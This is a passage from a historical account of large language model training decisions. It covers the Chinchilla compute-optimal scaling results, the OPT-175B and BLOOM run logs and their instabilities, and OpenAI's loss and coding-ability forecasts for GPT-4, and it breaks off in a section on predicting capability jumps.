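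In the first method, they trained models of various sizes four times each, varying the length of training by up to a factor of 16. Then, for each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found which model had reached the lowest loss.

For the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many different sizes with each one. Models that were too small could not learn enough, and models that were too large were trained on too little text, so plotting loss against size gave a U-shaped curve. The lowest point on the curve marked the best size for that budget.

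The third method fitted a single formula to all the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. With compute fixed at 6 × N × D, a lab can reduce one of these two terms only by increasing the other. The best split is the point where making the model slightly larger would lower the second term by exactly as much as it raised the third.

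All three methods led to nearly the same advice, which differed sharply from what Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. In the table, an exponent of 0.50 means the quantity should grow as the square root of compute. The last column follows from the exponents.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run for each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
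| Valleys at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 and 3.2 times |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 and 3.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 and 1.9 times |

If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter in DeepMind's results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the usual rule of thumb, and puts GPT-3 and Gopher at between one and two tokens per parameter.

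Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same long schedule for every model and used measurements taken partway through, while the rate was still high, as results for shorter runs. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. This distorted the results most at small compute budgets and made the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

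### Testing the new rule

DeepMind tested the prediction with one large run. By the three methods, the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in four. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score by any model would be 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early, with no more compute than DeepMind had used to train Gopher.

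The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the new rule, because some of the improvement must have come from other changes. DeepMind gave Chinchilla a better method of calculating corrections and stored a high-precision copy of its parameters, which was the remedy for Gopher's rounding problem. Training on four times as much text also makes it more likely that the test questions were in the training data, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of plain text prediction. They acknowledged that they had only two comparable large-scale runs, and that their curves bent slightly at high compute, so even the new rule might recommend models that were too large.

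### What PaLM's compute could have bought

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N² operations. For PaLM's budget,

N = √(2.5 × 10²⁴ / 120) ≈ 145 billion parameters

and 20 times as many tokens, or about 2.9 trillion. PaLM had almost four times the parameters and about a quarter of the tokens. Other large models of the time were in a similar position. The last column below gives the number of tokens that DeepMind's first method would require for a model of each size.

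| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens recommended for that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.7 trillion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.9 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | about 11 trillion |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | about 11 trillion |
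| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | about 1.5 trillion |

The PaLM team could not simply have switched to the better split, because that would have required nearly four times as much text. DeepMind's whole collection, which included books, news, code and web pages, came to about 2.35 trillion tokens. Google would have had to gather more than that, accept lower-quality text or repeat some of the text during training.

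It is also unclear whether the PaLM team knew about the Chinchilla results in time to use them when choosing the model's size. The two labs had the same owner, and at least one Google engineer, James Bradbury, is credited on both Gopher and PaLM. But the team had to fix the number of parameters before the training run, which took nine weeks. Narang and Chowdhery include Chinchilla in their comparisons, so they had its scores by the time PaLM was announced.

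PaLM still outperformed Chinchilla, as expected with more than four times the compute, but its lead was small on some tests. The PaLM paper reports a score of 69.3% on MMLU, less than two points above Chinchilla, which had about an eighth as many parameters.

### Corrections to the correction

Later researchers confirmed DeepMind's main conclusion but found a mistake in the analysis. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data from the published charts and repeated the third method. DeepMind's formula fitted those points poorly, and its margin of error was far too narrow. DeepMind had put the exponent for parameters between 0.454 and 0.455, a range that excluded the results of its own first two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* calculated that such precision would take more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. When *Chinchilla Scaling* fitted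 the formula properly, the third method agreed with the other two.

The mistake would have mattered to a lab that relied on the formula. DeepMind's version gave 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget. Extending it to PaLM's budget with the published exponent gives about 80 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens, almost twice as many tokens as the rule of 20 gives for that budget.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the original disagreement to how Kaplan's group counted parameters, a cause compatible with the learning-rate schedule explanation. The parameters the group left out make up a large share of a small model and a negligible share of a giant one, so this error also affected the small runs most and led to a large error when labs extrapolated from them to larger models.

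The corrected formula also gives an estimate of how much PaLM's size hurt its performance. It predicts a loss of about 1.95 for PaLM as Google trained it and 1.94 for the recommended model with 145 billion parameters. DeepMind fitted the formula to its own text, so only the difference between the two means much, and it is tiny. Near the optimal size, a lab can be wrong about size by a factor of four with little effect on the loss. But because loss falls so slowly with compute, Google could have matched PaLM's loss with roughly 40% less compute by dividing it better between parameters and training data.

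PaLM's extra parameters made it more expensive to run after training. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token it generates, so PaLM needed almost four times as much computation to answer a question as the recommended model would have. For a company with many users, the cost of that extra computation can outweigh the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use train smaller models on far more text per parameter.

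### Sizing runs by a rule that didn't last

Between 2020 and 2022, labs used several of the world's largest training runs to train models that were too big for the compute used to train them. The labs were right that more compute would lower the loss, and all of these models improved on their predecessors. The scaling laws were a better guide to whether a larger run would help than to how to design it. GPT-3's success did not show that the 2020 analysis was right about model size.

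Finding the mistake took little compute. The largest runs in DeepMind's second method used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP each, less than one eight-hundredth of what PaLM used. OpenAI or Google could have run similar tests in 2020 if they had suspected that the learning-rate schedule mattered. GPT-3's success gave them little reason to check, because a model that is too large for its compute still works, and nobody had trained the better, smaller model to compare it with.

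The episode also shows that parameter count is a poor basis for predicting what a model can do. In 2021, a regulator or safety team that used size as a warning sign would have worried about Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG but overlooked a model like Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and outperformed both on most tests. Compute would have been a better measure, but it would not have distinguished Gopher from Chinchilla, because DeepMind used the same amount to train each.

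## 2021–2022: Two runs whose decisions were recorded as they happened

Most public logs of giant training runs come from projects that set out to be open. The guide *ML Engineering* (2024) lists four from 2021 and 2022. One covers OPT-175B, which Meta trained to match GPT-3. Two others cover BLOOM and the trials before it. Hundreds of researchers built BLOOM, a multilingual model, on a French public supercomputer. Both models were almost exactly GPT-3's size, so their logs help check the published accounts of GPT-3 and PaLM.

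### Five engineers and a thousand chips

Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, described the project at a workshop in December 2022. According to Teague's unofficial notes, *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), the project had five engineers and about 1,000 GPUs for three months. The team calculated that the run needed 33 days of continuous training, which left about two months to design and tune the model. The notes do not record who at Meta approved the GPUs.

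Meta wanted to give outside researchers a model like GPT-3 that they could examine. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that they largely followed OpenAI's published settings, partly "to reduce risk of training instabilities". They began with settings from other work at Meta and moved toward OpenAI's by trial and error, making about ten false starts in the first month. A bug in the code that split the model across chips made some of these tests worthless, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a course chapter that quotes the log.

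Run 11 was the first attempt at full scale. The engineers watched its training curves, decided that it had major problems and replaced it with run 12. Over two months of run 12, hardware failures forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. They estimate that training restarted automatically at least 70 more times. A typical log entry reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a".

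*OPT-175B*, a technical note on the run, dates the training from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days. Zhang gives 56 days, and the week's difference may be the abandoned run 11. At the speed the chips reached, the computation needed about 33 days, as planned, so useful computation took up between 52% and 59% of the time. Bauer, Bode and colleagues estimate from the log that errors took up 18 of 54 days.

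### Changing the run while it was going

The loss also diverged repeatedly, meaning it rose and did not come back down. Part of the trouble was that the team used float16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent values above about 65,000. Very small corrections round to zero in this format, so the software multiplies them by a scale factor and lowers the factor whenever a number gets too large. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the factor tended to collapse to zero and the signals in the network's last layer rose sharply. They used these signs to choose which saved copy to restart from, and tried several remedies.

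| Change during the run | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate and restart from an earlier copy | Training recovered |
| Tighten the limit on the size of corrections, from 1.0 to 0.3 | Training became more stable early in the run |
| Switch to a simpler method of applying corrections | Progress soon stalled, and the team switched back |
| Reset the scale factor | Training recovered in some cases |
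| Install a newer version of the training software | The signals calmed down and training ran faster |

The engineers made these decisions themselves. According to Teague, they had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate. They had good evidence that something was going wrong, but much less evidence about which remedy would work. Zhang conceded in the abstract of a later talk, posted in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023), that such experimentation looks "rather haphazard", because nobody has the compute to test every choice.

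The OPT paper makes the work look tidier than the talk does. Its section on the training process begins with the final run and leaves out the ten false starts and the bug. It mentions float16 as an ordinary setting, whereas Zhang told the workshop that not using bfloat16, a format that can hold far larger numbers, had been an oversight. Meta was unusually open and still left this out of its paper, so the GPT-3 and PaLM papers could easily omit as much.

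When neither model had examples in the prompt, the finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. With examples, it tended to do worse than GPT-3.

### How a grant set the size of BLOOM

BLOOM began with conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the French agency that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the centre that runs it. They discussed what AI researchers could do with such a machine. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three quickly settled on a language model of around 100 billion parameters, because companies were training nearly all such models in private. GENCI granted the project computing time.

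For the final run, the grant provided 52 machines with eight A100 GPUs each for 18 weeks. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, explain how they worked backwards from this to a model:

1. They set aside four machines as spares, which left 384 GPUs for 3,024 hours, or about 1.16 million GPU-hours.
2. They assumed that each GPU would do 100 trillion useful operations per second. That gave 4,838 petaflop/s-days, which they rounded down to 4,500 to allow for breakdowns. It was still 23% more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.
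3. They fitted a scaling law to their own smaller models. It recommended 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens.
4. They treated 392 billion as an upper limit and chose 300–400 billion tokens instead, so that the model would see enough text in its rarer languages. By the rule of thumb for compute, this left room for about 160–200 billion parameters.

The team then measured the speed of 20 designs and compared three finalists. It rejected the fastest, which had 178 billion parameters and 82 layers, because one of its internal dimensions was much larger than in any published model. Of the other two, the team picked the one with 176 billion parameters and 70 layers, which ran 3% faster than the other and would also answer users more quickly.

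The scaling law in the third step had the same learning-rate flaw as OpenAI's. By departing from it for the sake of the rarer languages, the team moved closer to the split between parameters and tokens that DeepMind's Chinchilla study would soon recommend. For this budget, Chinchilla's rule would have given about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues doubted that they could have followed it even with hindsight, because they didn't have enough good multilingual text.

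### The small experiments and a large failure

To choose the details, the team trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and compared their average scores on 27 English-language tasks, where guessing would score 33.3%. It chose this size because the models were small enough to train repeatedly but still beat guessing. The team trained the options within each row below on the same amount of text, but scores cannot be compared across rows.

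| Choice | Average scores | BLOOM's design |
|---|---|---|
| How the model tracks the order of tokens | No method 41.2%, learned 41.7%, rotary 41.5%, ALiBi 43.7% | ALiBi |
| The function applied inside each layer | GELU 42.8%, SwiGLU 43.0% | GELU, which had seemed faster |
| An extra step that keeps the model's input signals stable | Without it 43.5%, with it 42.2% | With it |
| Languages in the training text | English only 41.7%, 13 languages 38.6% | 46 languages |

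The last two rows show the team accepting lower scores. It accepted worse English because it wanted a multilingual model, and it used the extra step to guard against unstable training. When the engineers tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters in 2021, the loss kept diverging. The step had made that model more stable, so they kept it in BLOOM even though it made the small models worse.

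*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) mentions the earlier model's "irreversible training divergences" in a few lines. In Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the engineers say they spent several months on that model and call it "a complete failure", which they blamed on float16. For BLOOM they switched to bfloat16 for most of the computation, which may have made the extra step unnecessary. They also kept a full-precision copy of the parameters, which Gopher had lacked. The 1.3-billion-parameter experiments could not have revealed any of this, because models that small trained without trouble. Zhang's team likewise found that settings which worked at smaller sizes could fail at full scale.

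The failure was useful because it came before the final run. BLOOM started on 11 March 2022 and was planned to last three to four months, according to a page BigScience (2022) wrote during the run. It took about three and a half months. One or two GPUs failed each week, and the longest interruptions lasted 5–10 hours. The loss spiked only once and quickly recovered. The BLOOM paper reports that the run used 1.08 million GPU-hours. GENCI gives the figure as "the equivalent of 5 million hours of computation", perhaps in a different unit.

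### What BigScience decided in the open

The collaboration, called BigScience, had more than 1,200 registered participants, and people from 38 countries contributed. It had 30 working groups on matters such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. Working documents were open to all participants by default. Before acting on a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone directly affected and everyone with relevant expertise. The groups' chairs spoke every two weeks. In an ethical charter, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), BigScience promised to share all internal meetings with the community.

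Akiki and colleagues write that they wanted to avoid the usual approach of "train first, ask questions later", but the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. Ideally, the data groups would have agreed on rules for handling text before they looked for sources, and then analysed the collection before anyone trained on it. The deadline forced them to do much of this at the same time, with mixed success.

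Open governance also had less influence over the size of the model than the number of participants suggests. The three founders had settled on a very large model before the working groups existed, and most of the groups then worked on how to build it. Hugging Face did most of the daily work during the run and assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training. With help from volunteers and outside engineers, these employees did much the same job as Meta's team of five.

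BLOOM needed approval from GENCI, a public funder, which is more outside scrutiny than anyone has documented for GPT-3. But GENCI was not neutral, because Requena had helped conceive the project.

### What each team could lose

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the run | GPT-3's published settings and about ten failed trials | GPT-3, a scaling law, small experiments and the failed 104-billion-parameter model |
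| Chips | 992 GPUs | 384 GPUs and 32 spares |
| Time available | three months | 18 weeks |
| Who provided the chips | Meta | GENCI |
| Who made decisions during the run | five engineers | mainly Hugging Face's engineers |

OPT's log includes the warning "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." If that figure covers the whole cluster, the 63 days of training cost about $3.8 million and the three-month allocation about $5.5 million. At the same price per GPU, BLOOM's final run would have cost about $2.6 million. Meta could easily afford to lose that much. BigScience's grant of computing time was harder to replace than the money, because the project had no other supercomputer.

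The final run was only part of each project's computing. BLOOM's final run produced about 37% of the emissions from all of BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, and the OPT team estimated its total emissions at roughly twice those of the final run. Meta has said that experiments can take ten times the resources of the final model "in some cases". If OpenAI's ratio of total computing to final run was similar to BLOOM's or OPT's, the low estimate of GPT-3's cost would rise from $5 million to $10–14 million. That would explain part of the gap between the estimates, although emissions are only a rough guide to cost.

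### The pull to continue

Both teams were willing to abandon a run. Meta's engineers dropped run 11 early, while BigScience's engineers spent months on the 104-billion-parameter model before giving up on it. Once run 12 was well under way, Meta's engineers made another fix each time training diverged, as Google's engineers did when PaLM's loss spiked.

Continuing the run may have been reasonable. Halfway through, starting again takes twice as much computing as finishing, so it makes sense only if the better model is worth the extra half run. Meta's deadline made restarting harder to justify. With so many interruptions, a run took about two months, so if the engineers had started again with bfloat16 in December, they would have needed the chips well into February. Idle machines were also expensive, which discouraged pausing to think, since even a doubtful experiment kept the chips busy.

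BigScience had planned to stop training after about 341 billion tokens, the full size of its text. The Chinchilla study appeared less than three weeks into the run, when the team could no longer change the model's size but could still train it for longer. At the end of the run, the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text. By the rule of thumb, this brought the total compute to about 4,480 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly the planned 4,500. The engineers had allowed for an extension by setting the learning rate to fall over 410 billion tokens, so it never reached its lowest value.

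Engineers on later open runs have faced the same choice. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* describes a spike in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, after which the loss did not return to its old level. The log reads, "I dunno why." The team skipped the step that had caused the trouble and tried another fix before resorting to "drastic action to end the spikes".

### Why a first attempt may be different

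OPT and BLOOM are better evidence of how engineers handle a troubled run than of how a lab decides to attempt something new. GPT-3 had already shown that a model of this size could work, and its paper gave both teams settings to start from. GPT-3 was a hundredfold step up from GPT-2, while BLOOM's budget was only a little larger than GPT-3's. When the loss diverged, Meta's engineers could assume they had made a mistake, whereas OpenAI's engineers in the same position would also have had to consider that the scaling trend might be ending.

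Labs also have different reasons for continuing a run. A team learns less about the trend from a disappointing replication than from a disappointing first attempt. A lab that expects a rival to reach the same result first may therefore tolerate more risk than Meta did, or it may stop sooner to save its chips for a better attempt. BigScience could not save its computing time for later, because its 18 weeks on the supercomputer would run out whether it used them or not.

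Neither team had much reason to expect abilities that GPT-3 lacked, apart from BLOOM's additional languages. The changes Zhang and colleagues list were all responses to broken hardware or unstable training, so they are poor evidence of whether engineers under the same deadline would have stopped a run because the model became unexpectedly capable.

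## 2021–2023: GPT-4 and the first published forecast of a run

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, nearly three years after presenting GPT-3. In its announcement post, *GPT-4*, OpenAI wrote that this was the first time it had accurately forecast how the training of a large model would turn out. The GPT-3 team also had a curve to guide it, but Tom Brown gave that curve only a 60% chance of holding. For GPT-4, OpenAI spent two years trying to make training predictable.

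Apart from the forecast, OpenAI published little about the run. In the technical report released with GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The forecast is the best-documented part of the decision to train GPT-4, and less is known about the rest than about the decision to train GPT-3.

### A rehearsal and a new computer

By early 2021 Amodei and several others who had worked on GPT-3 had left to found Anthropic. Those who stayed rebuilt OpenAI's training software over the next two years and designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In the credits of the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI lists Jakub Pachocki, who had trained the first Dota 2 bot, as overall lead for pre-training and Brockman as infrastructure lead, but does not say who approved the run.

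About a year before the launch, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on the new system as a "test run". The engineers found and fixed some bugs, and OpenAI credits this for a GPT-4 run that was "(for us at least!) unprecedentedly stable". BigScience had learned similar lessons from its failed 104-billion-parameter model, but that run didn't produce a usable model. A lab can easily justify a test run if it also gets a product out of it, and OpenAI later used GPT-3.5 to launch ChatGPT.

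Microsoft said little about where the computer was. *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft’s water consumption*, an Associated Press story by O'Brien and Fingerhut (2023), reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did not disclose until May 2023 that it was in Iowa. He said Microsoft had built the data centre exclusively for OpenAI to train GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times GPT-3's and eight times PaLM's. If GPT-3 took the equivalent of 500 chips for a year, GPT-4 would have taken more than three years on 10,000 chips of the same kind, the number of GPUs in OpenAI's earlier supercomputer. OpenAI therefore probably trained GPT-4 on faster chips, more of them, or both.

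At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked Altman whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He said it had cost more, but didn't explain what he was counting. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2024 estimated $78 million for computing alone. By Altman's figure, the run cost at least a tenth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI could probably have survived one failed run at that price, but not many.

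No outside body is known to have set conditions for the run. The closest thing was a condition on Microsoft's future data centres in West Des Moines. In July 2022, the company's data centres there pumped in about 11.5 million gallons of water for cooling, roughly 6% of all the water used in the district. That year the local water utility and the city government wrote that they would consider more data centres from Microsoft only if the company could significantly reduce its peak water use.

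### Forecasting the loss

Engineers normally find good settings for a model by trying several, but OpenAI wrote that this was not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's. It needed settings it could test on small models and carry over to the large one. In March 2022 researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI, including Pachocki, published a way to do this in *Tensor Programs V*. Their method adjusts a network's starting values and learning rates to its width, so that the best learning rate for a narrow network also works for a wide one. OpenAI has not published the settings it used for GPT-4.

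A forecast depends on this engineering, as BigScience's failure had shown. A curve fitted to well-trained small models can predict a large model's loss only if that model is also well trained.

To make the forecast, OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4 and recorded the compute C and the final loss of each. It then looked for the three numbers a, b and c with which this formula best matched the results:

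loss = a × C^(−b) + c

The constant c is the floor, like E in the Chinchilla formula, and the rest of the loss falls as a power law in compute. With the three numbers fixed, OpenAI could put GPT-4's compute into the formula to predict its loss.

The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues had no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys such fits and finds that nearly all give an exponent of about 0.05. An invented example shows why the floor matters over a long distance. Suppose the largest of the small models has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.0 is floor, and the other 1.0 falls with an exponent of 0.1. At that point the total loss is falling with an exponent of 0.05. A team that ignores the floor and extends this slope to 10,000 times the compute will expect

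2.0 × 10,000^(−0.05) = 1.26

while the model will really reach

1.0 + 1.0 × 10,000^(−0.1) = 1.40

The team would conclude that something had gone wrong with a perfectly healthy run, and might stop it.

The small models behind the loss forecast each used between about one ten-billionth and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest used slightly less compute than the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The fitted curve therefore covered six powers of ten in compute, and OpenAI extended it by another four, whereas GPT-3's team had extended its own curve by two.

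Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, says the small models together used about 0.1% of the resources for GPT-4. Models that each used 0.01% or less would be unlikely to add up to that, so he may have included a larger model that OpenAI used for a second forecast, about programming. Even at 0.1%, the forecast for a $100 million run would cost only $100,000.

OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve. OpenAI called the prediction accurate and published a chart, but gave no margin of error and did not disclose a, b or c.

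According to the technical report, OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the run started, without using any results from it, so the published forecast can't have been the reason for starting. OpenAI must have trained at least some of the small models earlier, and the team may well have had an informal version of the curve when it asked for the compute. Once the run was under way, the engineers could check its progress against the forecast. They had no published model of the same size to compare it with, as Meta's engineers did for OPT.

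Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, also describes scaling laws as a powerful tool for attracting investment. They let a team propose a project costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result will be worth money. But labs still relied on experience with earlier models, of which there were many more by 2022, to judge whether a lower loss would lead to a valuable product.

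### Coding problems that small models could sometimes solve

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, each with tests that a correct Python program must pass. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that over a group of problems the pass rates roughly followed

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

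where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm turns a curve that looks abrupt into a smooth one. Suppose a small model typically solves 5% of its attempts, for which −log(pass rate) is about 3.0. If a thousand times the compute divides that number by ten, it becomes 0.3, and the pass rate rises to 74%. Someone looking only at the percentages would see a jump, while someone plotting the logarithms of several small models could have seen it coming.

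For this forecast, OpenAI used models trained with up to one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, ten times the maximum it used to forecast the loss. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest of these models took about as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

The method works only for problems that small models can sometimes solve. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a team that samples 1,000 programs will probably see no successes, and the logarithm of a measured success rate of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It suspected that the same law held for the other problems but couldn't measure it.

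The team set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before the run. The technical report has a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

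This was an advance on GPT-3, for which OpenAI had expected better performance on tasks without saying how much better. But the forecast covered the least surprising part of the test. OpenAI left out the problems that no small model solved, because the method had no successes to extrapolate from, and those problems are the important ones for a lab worried about capability jumps. Programming also suits the method unusually well, because a computer can easily check thousands of attempts, whereas nobody can score legal arguments or plans for laboratory experiments that way.

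### A trend that reversed

In the technical report, OpenAI gave an example of an ability that it could not predict. The example came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one of the winning tasks, "hindsight neglect", the model reads the odds, stakes and outcome of a bet that someone took, and has to judge whether taking it was the right decision. In the prompt's worked examples, good bets win and bad ones lose, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. For example, a man might win after accepting a 94% chance of losing $50 for a 6% chance of winning $5, and the model should still judge that he made a bad decision.

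OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they grew. One plausible explanation is that larger models were better at picking up patterns from the examples, and picked up the mistaken rule that a decision is good if it wins. GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly. A researcher who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted a worse score, however well the loss curve fitted.

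OpenAI mentioned another recent result with a similar reversal, so GPT-4 was not the only case. Kaplan's group had recognised in 2020 that a curve can fit the loss well and still completely fail to predict performance on one task.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. It published no forecast for this or any other exam. Training GPT-3.5 had prepared the engineers for the larger run, but the model was a poor guide to what GPT-4 would be able to do. Bowman notes that professional forecasters also underestimated progress, since GPT-4 in early 2023 beat their prediction for 2025 on the one measure with a reported result. He compares investing in a record-sized run to "buying a mystery box", because the lab can be confident that it will get something valuable but not about what that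 will be.

### The wait before release

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded in 2026, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 finished training "in August or so" of 2022, which agrees with what OpenAI told the Associated Press in 2023. If the GPT-3.5 test run took place around March 2022, OpenAI had about five months to fix the bugs and train GPT-4. The Chinchilla study came out in the same period, so OpenAI may have had time to use it, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing GPT-4's parameter and token counts.

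Brockman said that GPT-4's importance was "very obvious from the first moment we talked to it", and that he spent the first week "just feeling the reality of it". His evidence was that he could ask it anything and get a fairly sensible answer, and that it earned a 5, the top grade, on Advanced Placement biology, a college-level exam for American school pupils. He was speaking almost four years later, just before announcing a new model, but Bill Gates described something similar in March 2023. In mid-2022, when GPT-4 was already in training or about to be, Gates had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass that exam. He knew OpenAI's work well, yet he expected this to take two or three years. That September he watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly.

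OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended, though Brockman called the gap a "six-month delay". In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months aligning the model, which meant training it further to be accurate and refuse harmful requests. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI also wanted to try out its systems for serving users before GPT-4 arrived, so it launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 at the end of November. He didn't expect people to love ChatGPT, because OpenAI had had to pay about 200 testers to use the early version, but it became the company's most successful product.

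Both reasons may be true. The safety work took months, and OpenAI would have needed some of that time to prepare for customers anyway. Even in March it expected to be "severely capacity constrained".

Nearly all the known safety work on GPT-4 came after training. The exception was the training text, which OpenAI had selected and filtered partly for safety. Altman said in March 2023 that OpenAI began giving the model to outside testers as soon as it was finished. More than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to make it misbehave, and OpenAI used what they found to train it further, for instance to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but conceded that users could still get around the safeguards. No public account describes anyone weighing the risks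 of the finished model before the run began, or identifies a result that would have made OpenAI stop the run.

The order matters because OpenAI also wrote in the launch post that the model's abilities seemed to come mainly from pre-training, and that the later training on human feedback did not improve its exam results. Most of what GPT-4 could do was therefore in place before the testers got it. They could influence how it answered and whether OpenAI released it, but their work came too late to inform the decision to train it. A few months of testing also can't find everything. Bowman points out that researchers discovered GPT-3's ability to reason step by step only several months after it was in wide use.

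### Who could check the forecast

Everything known about the forecast comes from OpenAI. It chose the test text, made the predictions, measured the results and decided which ones to publish. It could have made predictions for many abilities and published only the most accurate. The test text was its own code, so nobody else could measure the loss on it. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first large model whose performance it had accurately predicted, which leaves open whether it had tried to predict GPT-3.5's performance and failed.

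Outsiders have had to work from OpenAI's published chart. To compare the forecast with other scaling laws, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* used software to locate the circles in the chart, then fitted new curves to their positions. This method can show what kind of curve the published points follow, but not whether OpenAI left any points out or when it drew the forecast line.

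There are still good reasons to believe the main claim. Other labs had found smooth loss curves many times, so an accurate prediction was not surprising. OpenAI could also have omitted the group of coding problems on which its prediction was too optimistic and the task on which the trend reversed, but it reported both. The claim about timing most needs outside confirmation, since a curve drawn after the result is known can look identical to a forecast.

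A lab could easily settle that question by giving an outsider its predictions before the run, along with a list of everything it had tried to predict. OpenAI said in the technical report that it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large runs, but it did not say with whom.

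## 2022–2026: Can jumps in capability be predicted before a run?

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 left out the coding problems that no smaller model had solved, so OpenAI could not use it to predict a jump in ability. Researchers had been documenting such jumps for about a year when OpenAI published the forecast in March 2023, and they soon disagreed about whether the jumps were real.

### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

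Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Amodei, Kaplan and Tom Brown from the GPT-3 team, published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* in 2022. They wrote that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models, because a lower loss usually brings better average results across many tasks. But performance on a particular task can change abruptly, and they gave three examples.

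| Task | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Exam questions with four options, MMLU (Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs that solve a set problem (a Google model) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

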